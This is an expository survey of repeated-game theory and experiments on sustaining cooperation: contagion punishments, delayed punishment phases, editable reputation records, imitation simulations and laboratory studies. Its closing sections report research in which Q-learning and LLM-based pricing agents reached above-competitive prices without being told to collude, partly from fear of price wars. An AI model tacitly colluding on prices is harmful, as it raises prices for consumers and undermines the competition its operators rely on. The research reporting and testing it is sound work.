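A player who meets a defection in the first round knows that nearly everyone else is still cooperating. Defecting in the next round would earn the victim 1 more than cooperating, but it would probably make another player start defecting. By cooperating once more, the victim could delay the collapse of cooperation and benefit from the others' cooperation for longer. With eight players, this delay is worth up to 1.04 to a very patient victim, so the victim prefers not to punish when the discount factor δ is above about 0.98.

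Contagion is then still a Nash equilibrium but not a sequential equilibrium, which is the counterpart of subgame perfection for players who can't see everything that has happened. In a sequential equilibrium, every action must be optimal given the player's beliefs at that point. Those beliefs must treat deviations by different players as independent, so a victim can't conclude from one defection that everybody else has defected too.

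According to lecture slides by Pei (2023), *Community Enforcement Models with Complete Information*, Kandori's solution was to assume that cooperating with a defector causes a very large loss, so an infected player defects for self-protection. *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) shows that the loss from cooperating with a defector, instead of defecting too, is large enough at every δ if it is at least N − 2 times what each player gains from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With 100 players in the donation game, the loss would have to be 196 to meet this condition, but it is only 1. The condition is stricter than necessary in small populations, but few real situations with many players would satisfy it.

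Ellison instead made the punishment milder by adding a public lottery that can trigger an amnesty in any round, after which all players return to cooperating. If the contagion continues after each round with probability q, players weigh their choices as if their discount factor were δq. Eight players with a δ of 0.99 are too patient for contagion to work without amnesties, but a 10% chance of amnesty in each round lowers their effective discount factor to 0.89. At that level, contagion deters defection and victims are also willing to punish.

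A suitable q exists for any large enough δ because an additional infected player does less damage when many others are already infected. Ellison could therefore choose a q that leaves players indifferent about starting an infection but strictly preferring to spread one that has already started.

Instead of using a lottery, the players can treat the game as several separate games. If the eight players split it into 20 games, a defection in round 1 affects behaviour only in rounds 21, 41, 61 and so on. The discount factor between those rounds is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which is again in the range where contagion works.

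Camera and Gioffré show that making punishment milder through a chance of amnesty makes victims more willing to punish but also makes the first defection more tempting. Camera (2024) finds a similar trade-off for a norm that combines direct sanctions with a community sanction that operates in cycles. This norm deters defection less effectively than grim trigger but gives players a stronger incentive to punish, so it can be the better choice under some conditions.

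### When defection is not dominant

In the prisoner's dilemma, infected players always gain in the current round by defecting, even against a cooperator. In other games, players may not gain by carrying out the punishment. Suppose pairs of Cournot firms from a large population meet at random and agree to produce 1/4 each. A firm that has just seen a deviation is supposed to switch to the Nash quantity, 1/3, but nearly all its rivals still produce 1/4, and the best reply to that is 3/8. In some games, the victim would do best to keep playing the agreed action.

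*Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) illustrates the problem with a product-choice game. A seller chooses high or low effort, and a buyer, who can't observe the effort beforehand, buys a high-priced or low-priced product. The seller's payoff is listed first.

| | Buyer chooses high-priced | Buyer chooses low-priced |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes high effort | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Seller makes low effort | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

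Low effort is dominant for the seller. The buyer prefers the high-priced product if the seller makes high effort and the low-priced one otherwise, so the only Nash equilibrium is low effort with the low-priced product. This would be the two-action donation game if the buyer got 3 instead of 1 from buying the low-priced product from a high-effort seller. In an earlier draft, *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Deb and González-Díaz (2010) call this sort of game a minimal departure from the prisoner's dilemma.

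This difference makes contagion fail. Suppose there are M sellers and M buyers, and each seller meets a random buyer in every round. They agree on high effort and the high-priced product, and anyone who sees a deviation switches permanently to their Nash action. Proposition 1 in the 2019 paper states that these strategies are not a sequential equilibrium at any discount factor if M is greater than 2.

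To see why, take five sellers and five buyers, and suppose a seller cheats in the first round by making a low effort. The cheated buyer believes that the other four sellers have behaved well. In the second round, she meets the cheat again with probability 1/5 and an honest seller with probability 4/5. Her expected payoffs in that round are:

- High-priced product: 4/5 × 2 + 1/5 × (−1) = 1.4
- Low-priced product: 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0 = 0.8

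Punishing therefore lowers her immediate payoff by 0.6. It also lowers her later payoffs, because if she buys the low-priced product from an honest seller, that seller switches to low effort for good. If she meets the cheat again, her choice doesn't affect his future behaviour. She loses both now and later by punishing, so she won't do it at any value of δ. The sellers can foresee this, so they have no reason to fear her.

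Switching to the low-priced product raises a buyer's payoff in the current round only if she expects more than half of the sellers to make a low effort. With M = 2, one cheat is half of the sellers, so the two products give her the same expected payoff in the second round. In any larger market, one cheat is less than half of the sellers, so she would not gain in that round by switching.

### Delaying the punishment

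Deb and González-Díaz solve this problem with a three-phase strategy in which victims wait before punishing. By the time a cheated buyer is supposed to punish, she believes so many others have been cheated that cooperation will collapse whatever she does.

| Phase | Agreed actions | Response to a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| I, a long but fixed number of rounds | High effort, high-priced product | Cheated buyers wait until Phase II, then buy low-priced products for ever. Sellers ignore deviations by buyers. |
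| II, a shorter fixed number of rounds | Low effort, high-priced product | Anyone who sees a deviation switches to their Nash action for ever. |
| III, all later rounds | High effort, high-priced product | As in Phase II. |

In Phase I, sellers build trust by exerting high effort even though they could profit from cheating. Only their deviations matter, because a buyer who chose the low-priced product would only hurt herself.

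Suppose a seller cheats in round 1. He knows that his victim will start punishing when Phase II begins and that he can't prevent this. If Phase I is long enough, his best response is to keep cheating for the rest of it and take the extra profit. Each round of cheating probably reaches another buyer. With five buyers, the chance that a particular buyer avoids him for 20 rounds is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

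His victims keep buying high-priced products during Phase I because, with only one cheat among the sellers, those products still have the higher expected payoff. Contagion failed for the same reason. When Phase II begins, a cheated buyer expects nearly all the other buyers to start punishing, so holding back alone would barely delay the collapse. Every seller also makes a low effort in this phase, so she gets 0 in the current round from the low-priced product and −1 from the high-priced one.

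Phase II deals with a very unlikely case. A buyer who was cheated in every round of Phase I knows that she met the same seller each time and that no other buyer has been cheated. She might want to stay quiet to protect everyone's cooperation in Phase III. But the seller doesn't know that he kept meeting the same buyer. He thinks he has infected nearly everybody, so he will make a low effort in Phase III and start the collapse himself. Since she can't prevent it, she prefers to save 1 in each round of Phase II by buying the low-priced product. Phase II has to be long enough for these savings to outweigh anything she could gain in Phase III by waiting.

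Phase I must be much longer than Phase II. Otherwise, a seller who had cheated once might stop cheating to protect the profits of 3 a round that sellers earn in Phase II from buyers who still trust them.

A player who first sees a deviation in Phase III assumes that deviations began in round 1 and have been spreading ever since. Having seen none until now suggests to the player that they have not spread far. But if Phase I is long enough, both in absolute terms and relative to Phase II, the player still concludes that most others are infected, and so prefers to join them.

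### Which games the delay works for

The result applies to two-player games with any finite number of actions, under these conditions:

- The stage game has a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by changing their action. Otherwise, a punisher who thinks some partners may still be cooperating might prefer a different action.
- In some combination of actions, one player would gain by deviating and the other would lose. The players use this combination in Phase I.
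- The two populations are large enough. The minimum size depends only on the stage game.
- The players are patient enough.

The delayed punishment needs a large population, even though a large population makes cooperation harder to sustain under plain contagion. In a large population, a cheated buyer is unlikely to meet the cheat in any given round of Phase I, so she is willing to keep buying high-priced products. A designer should fix the population size first, then the length of Phase II, then the length of Phase I, and finally δ. Longer early phases delay the rewards of Phase III, so they require more patience.

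The donation game with two or three levels meets the conditions on the stage game. The Cournot duopoly also meets them if firms choose from a finite list of quantities that includes 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8. When one firm produces 1/4 and the other 3/8, the firm producing 1/4 would gain by producing more, while the other is already making its best reply.

Patient players can get arbitrarily close to their target payoffs, but the agreement must give both players more than the Nash equilibrium and can use only outcomes in which both play their Nash action or neither does. In the product-choice game, both players get 2 or both get 0 in these outcomes, so the strategy can't support an agreement that favours the sellers. A more general theorem from 2020, described by Wolitzky, covers nearly all feasible payoffs above the minmax level, but its strategy is much more complicated.

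Ellison's players have to adjust the punishment to δ, whereas Deb and González-Díaz's strategy works at every δ above its threshold. Its main weakness is that players must believe the first deviation happened in round 1. They can believe this only if they all know when the game started. Deb and González-Díaz also assume that early deviations are far more likely than late ones. If players made mistakes equally often in every round, a cheated buyer could no longer assume that most others had been cheated too, and she might not punish.

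### Players who always defect

Under Ellison's milder punishments, cooperation can survive occasional mistakes in a population of a given size, because an amnesty eventually ends each outbreak of defection. A few players who never cooperate are a greater problem, since they start a new outbreak after every amnesty.

Wolitzky describes a theorem, proved with Takuo Sugaya, about an anonymous prisoner's dilemma in which each player independently has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always defects. In a large enough population, the average payoff is close to that of mutual defection in every Nash equilibrium, however patient the players are.

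The reason is that a rational player can imitate the permanent defectors. Suppose 10,000 players each have a 1% chance of being a permanent defector. There are usually between 80 and 120 of them, so the other players can hardly tell whether there are 100 or 101. A rational player who always defects therefore has little effect on how the population behaves, and saves the cost of cooperating in every round. In equilibrium, no strategy that always or often cooperates can be much better than always defecting.

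Players who recognise their partners can treat each relationship as a separate game and use grim trigger in each, so that a permanent defector spoils only their own relationships. This helps only if partners meet often. With 101 players, one sits out each round, and two particular players meet about once in 100 rounds. A δ of 0.99 between rounds falls to about 0.37 over 100 rounds, barely above the 1/3 that the donation game requires.

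### Records that players can change

Records of past behaviour allow strangers to punish the right person. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that is updated systematically. In an effectively infinite population, cooperation requires some such information, because defection that spreads from one player would never come back to them.

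People can tamper with their records. For example, a firm may persuade customers to delete bad reviews or write good ones. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies a very large population in which each player's actions generate signals, such as reviews, that go on the player's record. A fixed fraction of players leave after every round, and newcomers replace them. Before each match, players can either erase any signals from their own record or add as many as they like. Before choosing an action, each player sees only the partner's resulting record, and doesn't know how long the partner has been playing.

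The main theorem is about players with a strictly dominant action, such as defecting in the donation game. If they can erase signals, and their chance of surviving each round is close enough to 1, they choose the dominant action almost all the time in every equilibrium. The same is true if they can add signals, provided the signals are noisy, meaning that no signal can rule out any of the player's actions. The theorem holds time preference fixed as the chance of survival rises. The result is surprising because a higher chance of survival also raises the overall discount factor, which usually makes cooperation easier.

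If players can erase signals from their records, one with a good record can defect, delete the resulting signal and show the same record in the next round. The value of a player's future therefore never falls. A player will give up the immediate gain from defecting only if cooperating raises that value, which has an upper limit.

In the three-level donation game, no stream of payoffs is worth more than 3/(1 − δ), and defecting guarantees at least 0. Moderating costs 0.5 and cooperating costs 1, so each round of either must raise the expected value of the future by at least 0.5/δ. The expected number of such rounds in an endless life is therefore at most 6δ/(1 − δ), which is fewer than 54 if players discount the future by 10% a round on top of the risk of leaving. At most about 5% of all actions can then be moderating or cooperating if players stay for 1,000 rounds on average, and about 0.5%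 if they stay for 10,000.

If players can add signals to their records, their expected future payoff never rises, because they could already have shown any record they might have later. They cooperate only if defecting would lower that payoff. When signals are noisy, cooperating sometimes produces the bad signal too, so the payoff falls on average even for cooperators. It can't keep falling forever, so cooperation can't last. If signals are perfectly accurate, cooperating need not lower the payoff. Grim trigger, in which each player cooperates as long as neither record contains a defection, then works because players can add good signals but can't hide a defection.

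Some cooperation can survive among players who stay for an intermediate time, if they are patient enough and the signals are accurate enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, if players can only erase, cooperation also requires that defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, and if they can only add, it requires the opposite.

In Pei's equilibrium for players who can erase signals from their records, those who have not yet earned a good signal cooperate with those who have, and sometimes with one another. Players with a good signal always defect. Cooperating is in effect a requirement for entry, and the system breaks down if players stay so long that there are too few newcomers to cooperate with them.

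The two-action donation game satisfies neither condition, because defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the partner does. If records depend only on a player's own actions, and players can erase signals or add noisy ones, then players always defect, however long they live, in every equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs. The additivity that makes reactive strategies easy to check therefore rules out cooperation in this setting.

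A player who rejoins under a new name in effect erases their whole record at once. Wolitzky reports a 2001 result that if players can do this and sometimes make mistakes, their earnings in the prisoner's dilemma have a limit below the full-cooperation level, however patient they are. They can get close to this limit if newcomers always cooperate while established players sometimes defect against them, because a player who cheats and rejoins is then treated as a newcomer again.

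## Evidence from simulations, people and learning algorithms

When everyone uses an equilibrium strategy, nobody has a reason to abandon it. But players may never adopt one, and those who cooperate may not be prepared to punish deviations. Researchers have studied both possibilities by simulating populations that imitate their most successful members, by observing people in the laboratory, and by training pricing algorithms and then interfering with them.

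### Which strategies spread by imitation

Lesigang and colleagues also simulated which of the equilibria a population would adopt. Their population has 100 players, who all start with the same strategy and play the three-level donation game in pairs, without discounting. In each of 10⁸ steps, one player switches to a reactive strategy drawn at random. Players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, and each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The benefit of full cooperation varies from 2.2 to 4, and the other payoffs stay as before.

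A random strategy almost never satisfies an exact equality, so the simulation also counts strategies that come close. For example, a strategy still counts as settling on moderation if it responds to moderation with each of the other actions at most 5% of the time.

When full cooperation gives a low benefit, the most common equilibria settle on moderation. Full cooperation replaces moderation as the benefit rises, but not as soon as it becomes efficient, which happens when the benefit passes 2.5. At a benefit of 3, moderation is still very common, even though players get 1.5 a round when everyone moderates and would get 2 if everyone cooperated fully.

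A single player can't profitably lead such a population to full cooperation. When the benefit is 3, a strategy that settles on moderation is an equilibrium only if it gives an average of at most 2.5 to an opponent who always cooperates. That opponent gives up 0.5 more than a moderator and receives at most 0.5 more in return.

Lesigang and colleagues tested how well each class of equilibrium lasts by generating 100 examples of each and pitting every example against 10⁵ random strategies. At a benefit of 3, strategies that settle on moderation were displaced least often. At 3.5, strategies that settle on full cooperation were about as hard to displace as those that settle on moderation, but were much more common in the main simulation.

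The rest of the explanation is that random changes produce some equilibria more easily than others. Suppose a strategy answers the action it settles on with the same action, and we draw its other two responses at random, with every mix of the three actions equally likely. The conditions in the theorem then give the chance that the strategy is an equilibrium:

| Action the strategy settles on | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 3.5 |
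|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 61% | 77% |
| Moderate | 34% | 26% |
| Defect | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Equilibria that settle on defection are rare because they can give an average of at most 1 to an opponent who always cooperates and at most 0.5 to one who always moderates, and few random strategies give so little. Equalizers, which make all the opponent's actions equally good, have as many free parameters as the equilibria that settle on a single action, but new strategies displaced them more often than they displaced any other class.

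These results depend on drawing new strategies uniformly at random. People are probably far more likely to try copying the other player than to try an arbitrary mix of responses. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how well strategies last than of how often they arise.

### More levels of investment

Stewart, Parsons and Plotkin directly tested whether having more than two actions helps a population cooperate (*Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity*, 2016). In their game, two players each invest an amount between 0 and 1. The total is multiplied by a factor r between 1 and 2, then split equally. Each unit invested therefore returns r/2 to each player.

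One simulation study compared populations of 100 players who could invest only 0 or 1 with populations whose players could choose among 11 levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Strategies could depend on both players' last actions. The results are averages over 10⁵ simulated populations, and new strategies took over at least 10⁶ times in each.

With a low r, the players with 11 levels invested and earned more than the players with two. With a high r, they earned about 10% less.

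Both effects follow from how little punishment a strategy needs. Suppose a player normally invests C₂ and punishes by reducing this to C₁. An opponent who never invests gets rC₁/2 a round from a player who keeps punishing, while cooperating would give (r − 1)C₂. In a large population, punishment can therefore deter freeloading if

C₁/C₂ ≤ 2(r − 1)/r.

The punisher has to cut investment to a third of its normal level at r = 1.2, to two thirds at r = 1.5, and to about 89% at r = 1.8. Stewart and colleagues prove that a strategy with only two investment levels can then resist every newcomer, including those who invest amounts the strategy never uses. The required cuts are slightly larger in a population of 100.

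A population can thus settle at any level that has a low enough level beneath it to serve as the punishment. Extra levels provide more cooperative strategies that last, which are rare when r is low, but when r is high they also create many ways for the population to get stuck below the maximum investment. With 101 levels and r = 1.5, more than 3,000 pairs of levels meet the condition, and nearly all of them keep investment below the maximum.

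Two papers report more favourable results for intermediate actions. *Beyond the prisoner's dilemma* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies games with three actions and any number of players, and identifies conditions under which strategies that settle on cooperation are equilibria for a wider range of parameters than with two actions. A companion paper, *Direct reciprocity in multi-action repeated games* (2026), finds that adding actions between cooperation and defection fosters cooperation more effectively than a binary choice, and identifies which types of intermediate action have this effect.

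The type of extra action also matters in the donation game, where moderate cooperation requires less patience than full cooperation only because it gives more benefit per unit of cost. In the investment game of Stewart and colleagues, every unit invested brings the same return, which may partly explain why adding investment levels often did harm.

### Strategies that people programmed

In most experiments, researchers see what people do but not what they would have done if their opponent had behaved differently. Uhlich, Mitzkewitz and Selten avoided this problem in *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players* (1997) by asking people to write complete strategies. Mitzkewitz's *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination* (2018) reprints the study in full.

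Twenty-four economics students in a 1987 seminar at Bonn University played a 20-round Cournot game up to three times, against changing opponents, and then programmed strategies for three computer tournaments. The firms had different costs. In the stage game's Nash equilibrium, the firm with the lower unit cost produces 111 and earns 2,501, and the other produces 69 and earns 3,501.

The students took time to learn to cooperate. In the first game, no pair had both players earning at least their Nash profits. In the third, both players earned more than their Nash profits in 8 of the 12 pairs. By the final tournament, which had 23 usable strategies, both firms did so in 983 of the 1,012 simulated games.

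Most of the final strategies began with one to four fixed outputs, which often fell from round to round to signal a willingness to cooperate. For the main part of the game, 18 of the 23 strategies had an "ideal point", a pair of outputs that the student considered a fair compromise and that earned both firms more than the Nash equilibrium would. The average ideal point was 87 for the low-cost firm and 49.4 for the other, which would earn them about 3,630 and 4,300.

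The strategies pursued this goal through a "measure-for-measure policy", which adapts matching to firms with different costs. In one version, a firm matches its opponent's position on a line from the Nash outputs to the ideal point. If the high-cost firm produces 59, about halfway between 49.4 and 69, the low-cost firm produces about 99, halfway between 87 and 111.

If the opponent produced more than its Nash quantity, 12 of the 23 strategies responded with their own Nash quantity. None of the 23 punished more harshly than that, so none used anything like the stick phase of a stick-and-carrot punishment. Some of the other 11 stopped punishing an opponent who persistently overproduced and cut their own output to limit their losses, which left them open to exploitation.

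The milder response was enough to deter a brief deviation from the average ideal point. The low-cost firm could gain about 1,140 in one round by producing 121 instead of 87. If its rival then produced the Nash quantity for a round while the firm returned to 87, the firm would lose about 1,700.

The students knew which round was the last, so backward induction rules out these strategies as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They discussed this argument but accepted it only for the end of the game, where 21 of the 23 strategies stopped cooperating for the last one to four rounds.

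The students also gave up on optimising. Only 5 of the final strategies tried to predict the opponent's behaviour. 22 never randomised, because the students had come to think that cooperation requires predictability. One program that estimated its opponent's responses and computed an approximate best reply to them came 20th. Strategies with more of the typical features tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.62.

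Mitzkewitz cautions that the students did not develop their strategies independently. They had played against each other, seen the results of earlier tournaments and discussed them in class, so another group might have converged on something else. Success in the tournament also depended on meeting similar strategies, so it is weak evidence of how measure-for-measure would do against a rival designed to exploit it.

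### How people respond to a price cut

Wright (2013), in *Punishment strategies in repeated games*, obtained similar evidence from a game that ended at a random round. One hundred pairs of people set prices over the internet, with a few days for each decision. Occasionally they had to enter a strategy for the next round instead of a single price, giving the price they would set for each price the other player might charge.

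Between 90% and 95% of them responded to a deviation less harshly than grim trigger would, and responded more strongly to larger deviations. Those who used tit-for-tat went on to earn the most, even after Wright accounted for their earlier earnings.

The experiment shows that people punish in proportion at first, but not what they would do later, because each strategy covered only one round. A player who began with a small price cut might have made larger ones afterwards or kept prices low for a long time.

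Strangers also seem reluctant to use harsh punishments. Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona (2022) note in *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation* that people in laboratories rarely carry out the grim punishments that theories of community enforcement rely on.

### Do people cooperate more when they have more choices?

Experiments that compare small and large sets of actions disagree about the effect on cooperation, partly because they study different kinds of groups.

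| Experiment | Players | Choices compared | Effect of more choices on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangadharan and Nikiforakis | Groups of four, known last round | Two or more than two | Lower |
| Camera and colleagues | Fixed pairs, random end | 2 or 13 | None |
| Camera and colleagues | Groups of 12 strangers, random end | 2 or 13 | Higher, if modest effort pays well |
| Martínez-Martínez and Normann | Groups of two to nine, random end | Two or a continuous range | Much lower |

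Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009, *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*) found that groups of four cooperated more in a public goods game when they had fewer options.

Camera and colleagues had 384 students play a game in which one player, the donor, can spend points to help another. Players swap roles every round. In the basic version, the donor spends either 0 or 6 points, and spending 6 gives the recipient 15. In the flexible versions, the donor can spend any multiple of 0.5 from 0 to 6. Everyone played both in fixed pairs and in groups of 12 with random partners, where they saw only the group's average contribution. Each game lasted at least 16 rounds and then continued with probability 0.8 after every round.

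Theory gives no reason to expect the extra options to help. Grim trigger sustains full cooperation in every version if δ is at least 6/15 = 0.4, and the experiment used δ = 0.8. It works even among the 12 strangers, because the public average shows that somebody has deviated. The intermediate amounts only add equilibria with lower payoffs.

The fixed pairs behaved as this reasoning suggests, and flexibility made no difference to them. But the strangers cooperated more when they had flexibility, in some versions by roughly half. Flexibility helped when each point spent gave the recipient 2.5 points, and when the return jumped at a low level, so that spending 1.5 points gave the recipient 8.25. It did not help when donors had to spend 5 points to reach the jump. In the versions where it helped, fewer people defected all the time.

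A likely reason is that a donor who spends 6 points keeps nothing in that round and has to rely on strangers to give in return. Spending 3 leaves the donor with 3, as much as a recipient gets when the donor gives nothing. Partial cooperation thus lets the donor take part without risking everything, which matters less to a player who can respond directly to a partner.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found the opposite effect in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Their players could change actions at any moment during games that lasted 60 seconds on average. The payoffs from joint cooperation, joint defection and a lone deviation did not depend on group size, so neither did the patience that grim trigger requires.

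That threshold was also far below the actual δ. In the basic version, each player gets 14 under full cooperation and 10 under full defection, and a lone defector gets 18, so δ must be at least 4/8 = 0.5. In the most tempting version, where a lone defector gets 22, δ must be at least 2/3. Even if players take a second to react, a game that lasts 60 seconds on average has a δ of about 0.98 between reactions.

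Cooperation nevertheless fell as groups grew, and fell sharply when players could choose from a continuous range of actions. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect of group size to uncertainty about what others will do. They suggest that intermediate levels of cooperation led to escalating conflict instead of gradually building trust. Matching without generosity could produce this pattern, as it does when players make mistakes.

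The speed of play is unlikely to be the cause. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), pairs played two-action prisoner's dilemmas for 60 seconds and could switch actions at any time. In most versions, the median pair spent about 90% of the time in mutual cooperation, even though everyone knew when the game would end. Players cooperated less than half as much when they could see each other's choices only at the end of each of eight intervals, and hardly cooperated when they made one choice for the whole minute.

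Fast reactions shrink the gain from deviating. In the easiest version, a defector earns at a rate of 14 instead of 10 until the other player responds, after which both earn at a rate of 4. If the response comes after one second, the defector gains very little. In later sessions with up to 60 intervals a minute, cooperation rose almost linearly as the intervals became shorter.

The experiments suggest that extra levels of cooperation help most when they bring in people who would otherwise give nothing. Players who are already willing to cooperate fully may do better with fewer options, because there are then no small deviations to misread or copy.

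### The forced-deviation test

High prices or contributions do not prove that players are using a punishment strategy, because the players might not have noticed that they could gain by deviating. With computer programs, researchers can check by making one deviate and watching how the other responds.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues made this test well known in their 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They let pricing algorithms play against each other until their behaviour settled. They then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round, gave it back control and tracked both prices over the following rounds.

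Different strategies respond differently to a deviation. Suppose two Cournot firms have settled on producing 1/4 each, and we force firm 1 to produce its best deviation, 3/8, for one round. The last column shows how this changes firm 1's total discounted profit at δ = 0.95.

| Strategy of both firms | Next round: firm 1, firm 2 | Later rounds | Change in firm 1's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always produce 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4 each | +0.016 |
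| Permanent Nash reversion | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 each | −0.248 |
| Stick and carrot | 5/12, 5/12 | 1/4 each | −0.037 |
| Repayment | 0, 2/3 | 1/4 each | −0.103 |
| Matching | 1/4, 3/8 | They swap outputs every round | −0.144 |

If firm 1 gains from the forced deviation, the threat of punishment can't be keeping it at 1/4. If it loses, the rival's response is strong enough to deter that deviation.

Testing one deviation is not enough when there are many actions. Matching easily passes the test in the table, but a matching firm that produces between 0.25 and 0.2625 gains slightly at δ = 0.95, because small deviations are the hardest for matching to deter. A tester should therefore force deviations of several sizes. Forcing a generous deviation, such as a price rise, is also useful, because an algorithm that responds to it as it would to a price cut may just be reacting to an unfamiliar situation.

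The algorithms in the 2020 study used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices and two firms, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The algorithms discounted future profits at δ = 0.95 and could not communicate.

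The algorithms learned to charge prices well above the Nash level. When one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and prices then climbed back over several rounds, so the cut usually lost money. This punishment is milder than grim trigger and, unlike one-for-one matching, it ends. Of the punishments described earlier, it most resembles the proportionate responses in which each shortfall is smaller than the one before.

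### Do high prices depend on punishment?

Later work questioned whether punishment explains the high prices that algorithms reach. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that such prices can come from imperfect exploration. An algorithm that stops experimenting too early may never learn that undercutting is profitable.

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations directly by freezing one algorithm's strategy and computing the most profitable response to it. If the best response is to keep the price high, the frozen strategy contains an effective threat. If undercutting would pay, the other algorithm has failed to learn to do so. This check is more thorough than forcing one deviation because it covers every plan the other firm could follow, including a long series of small price cuts.

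Prices can also be high when neither seller makes threats and both do well by their own standards. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024). In their model, the first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The second seller then chooses a pricing rule suited to that algorithm. Prices can end up close to the monopoly level even if the second seller's rule ignores everything the first seller does, and so can't punish it.

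Banning algorithms that retaliate would therefore not necessarily lower prices. Successful cooperation between two learning algorithms is also poor evidence that the punishment strategy would work against a different opponent.

The prospect of punishment can affect a language model's choices even if the model has never experienced punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pricing agents based on such models compete in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions strongly affected how high prices went. The study found that concern about starting a price war was part of the reason.

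An agent with that concern may keep its price high even against a rival that would never retaliate. To find out whether a threat is real, a tester has to force the agent to deviate and see how the rival responds. To find out whether the threat is what keeps prices high, the tester also has to change what the agent believes about the rival's response and see whether the agent lowers its price.
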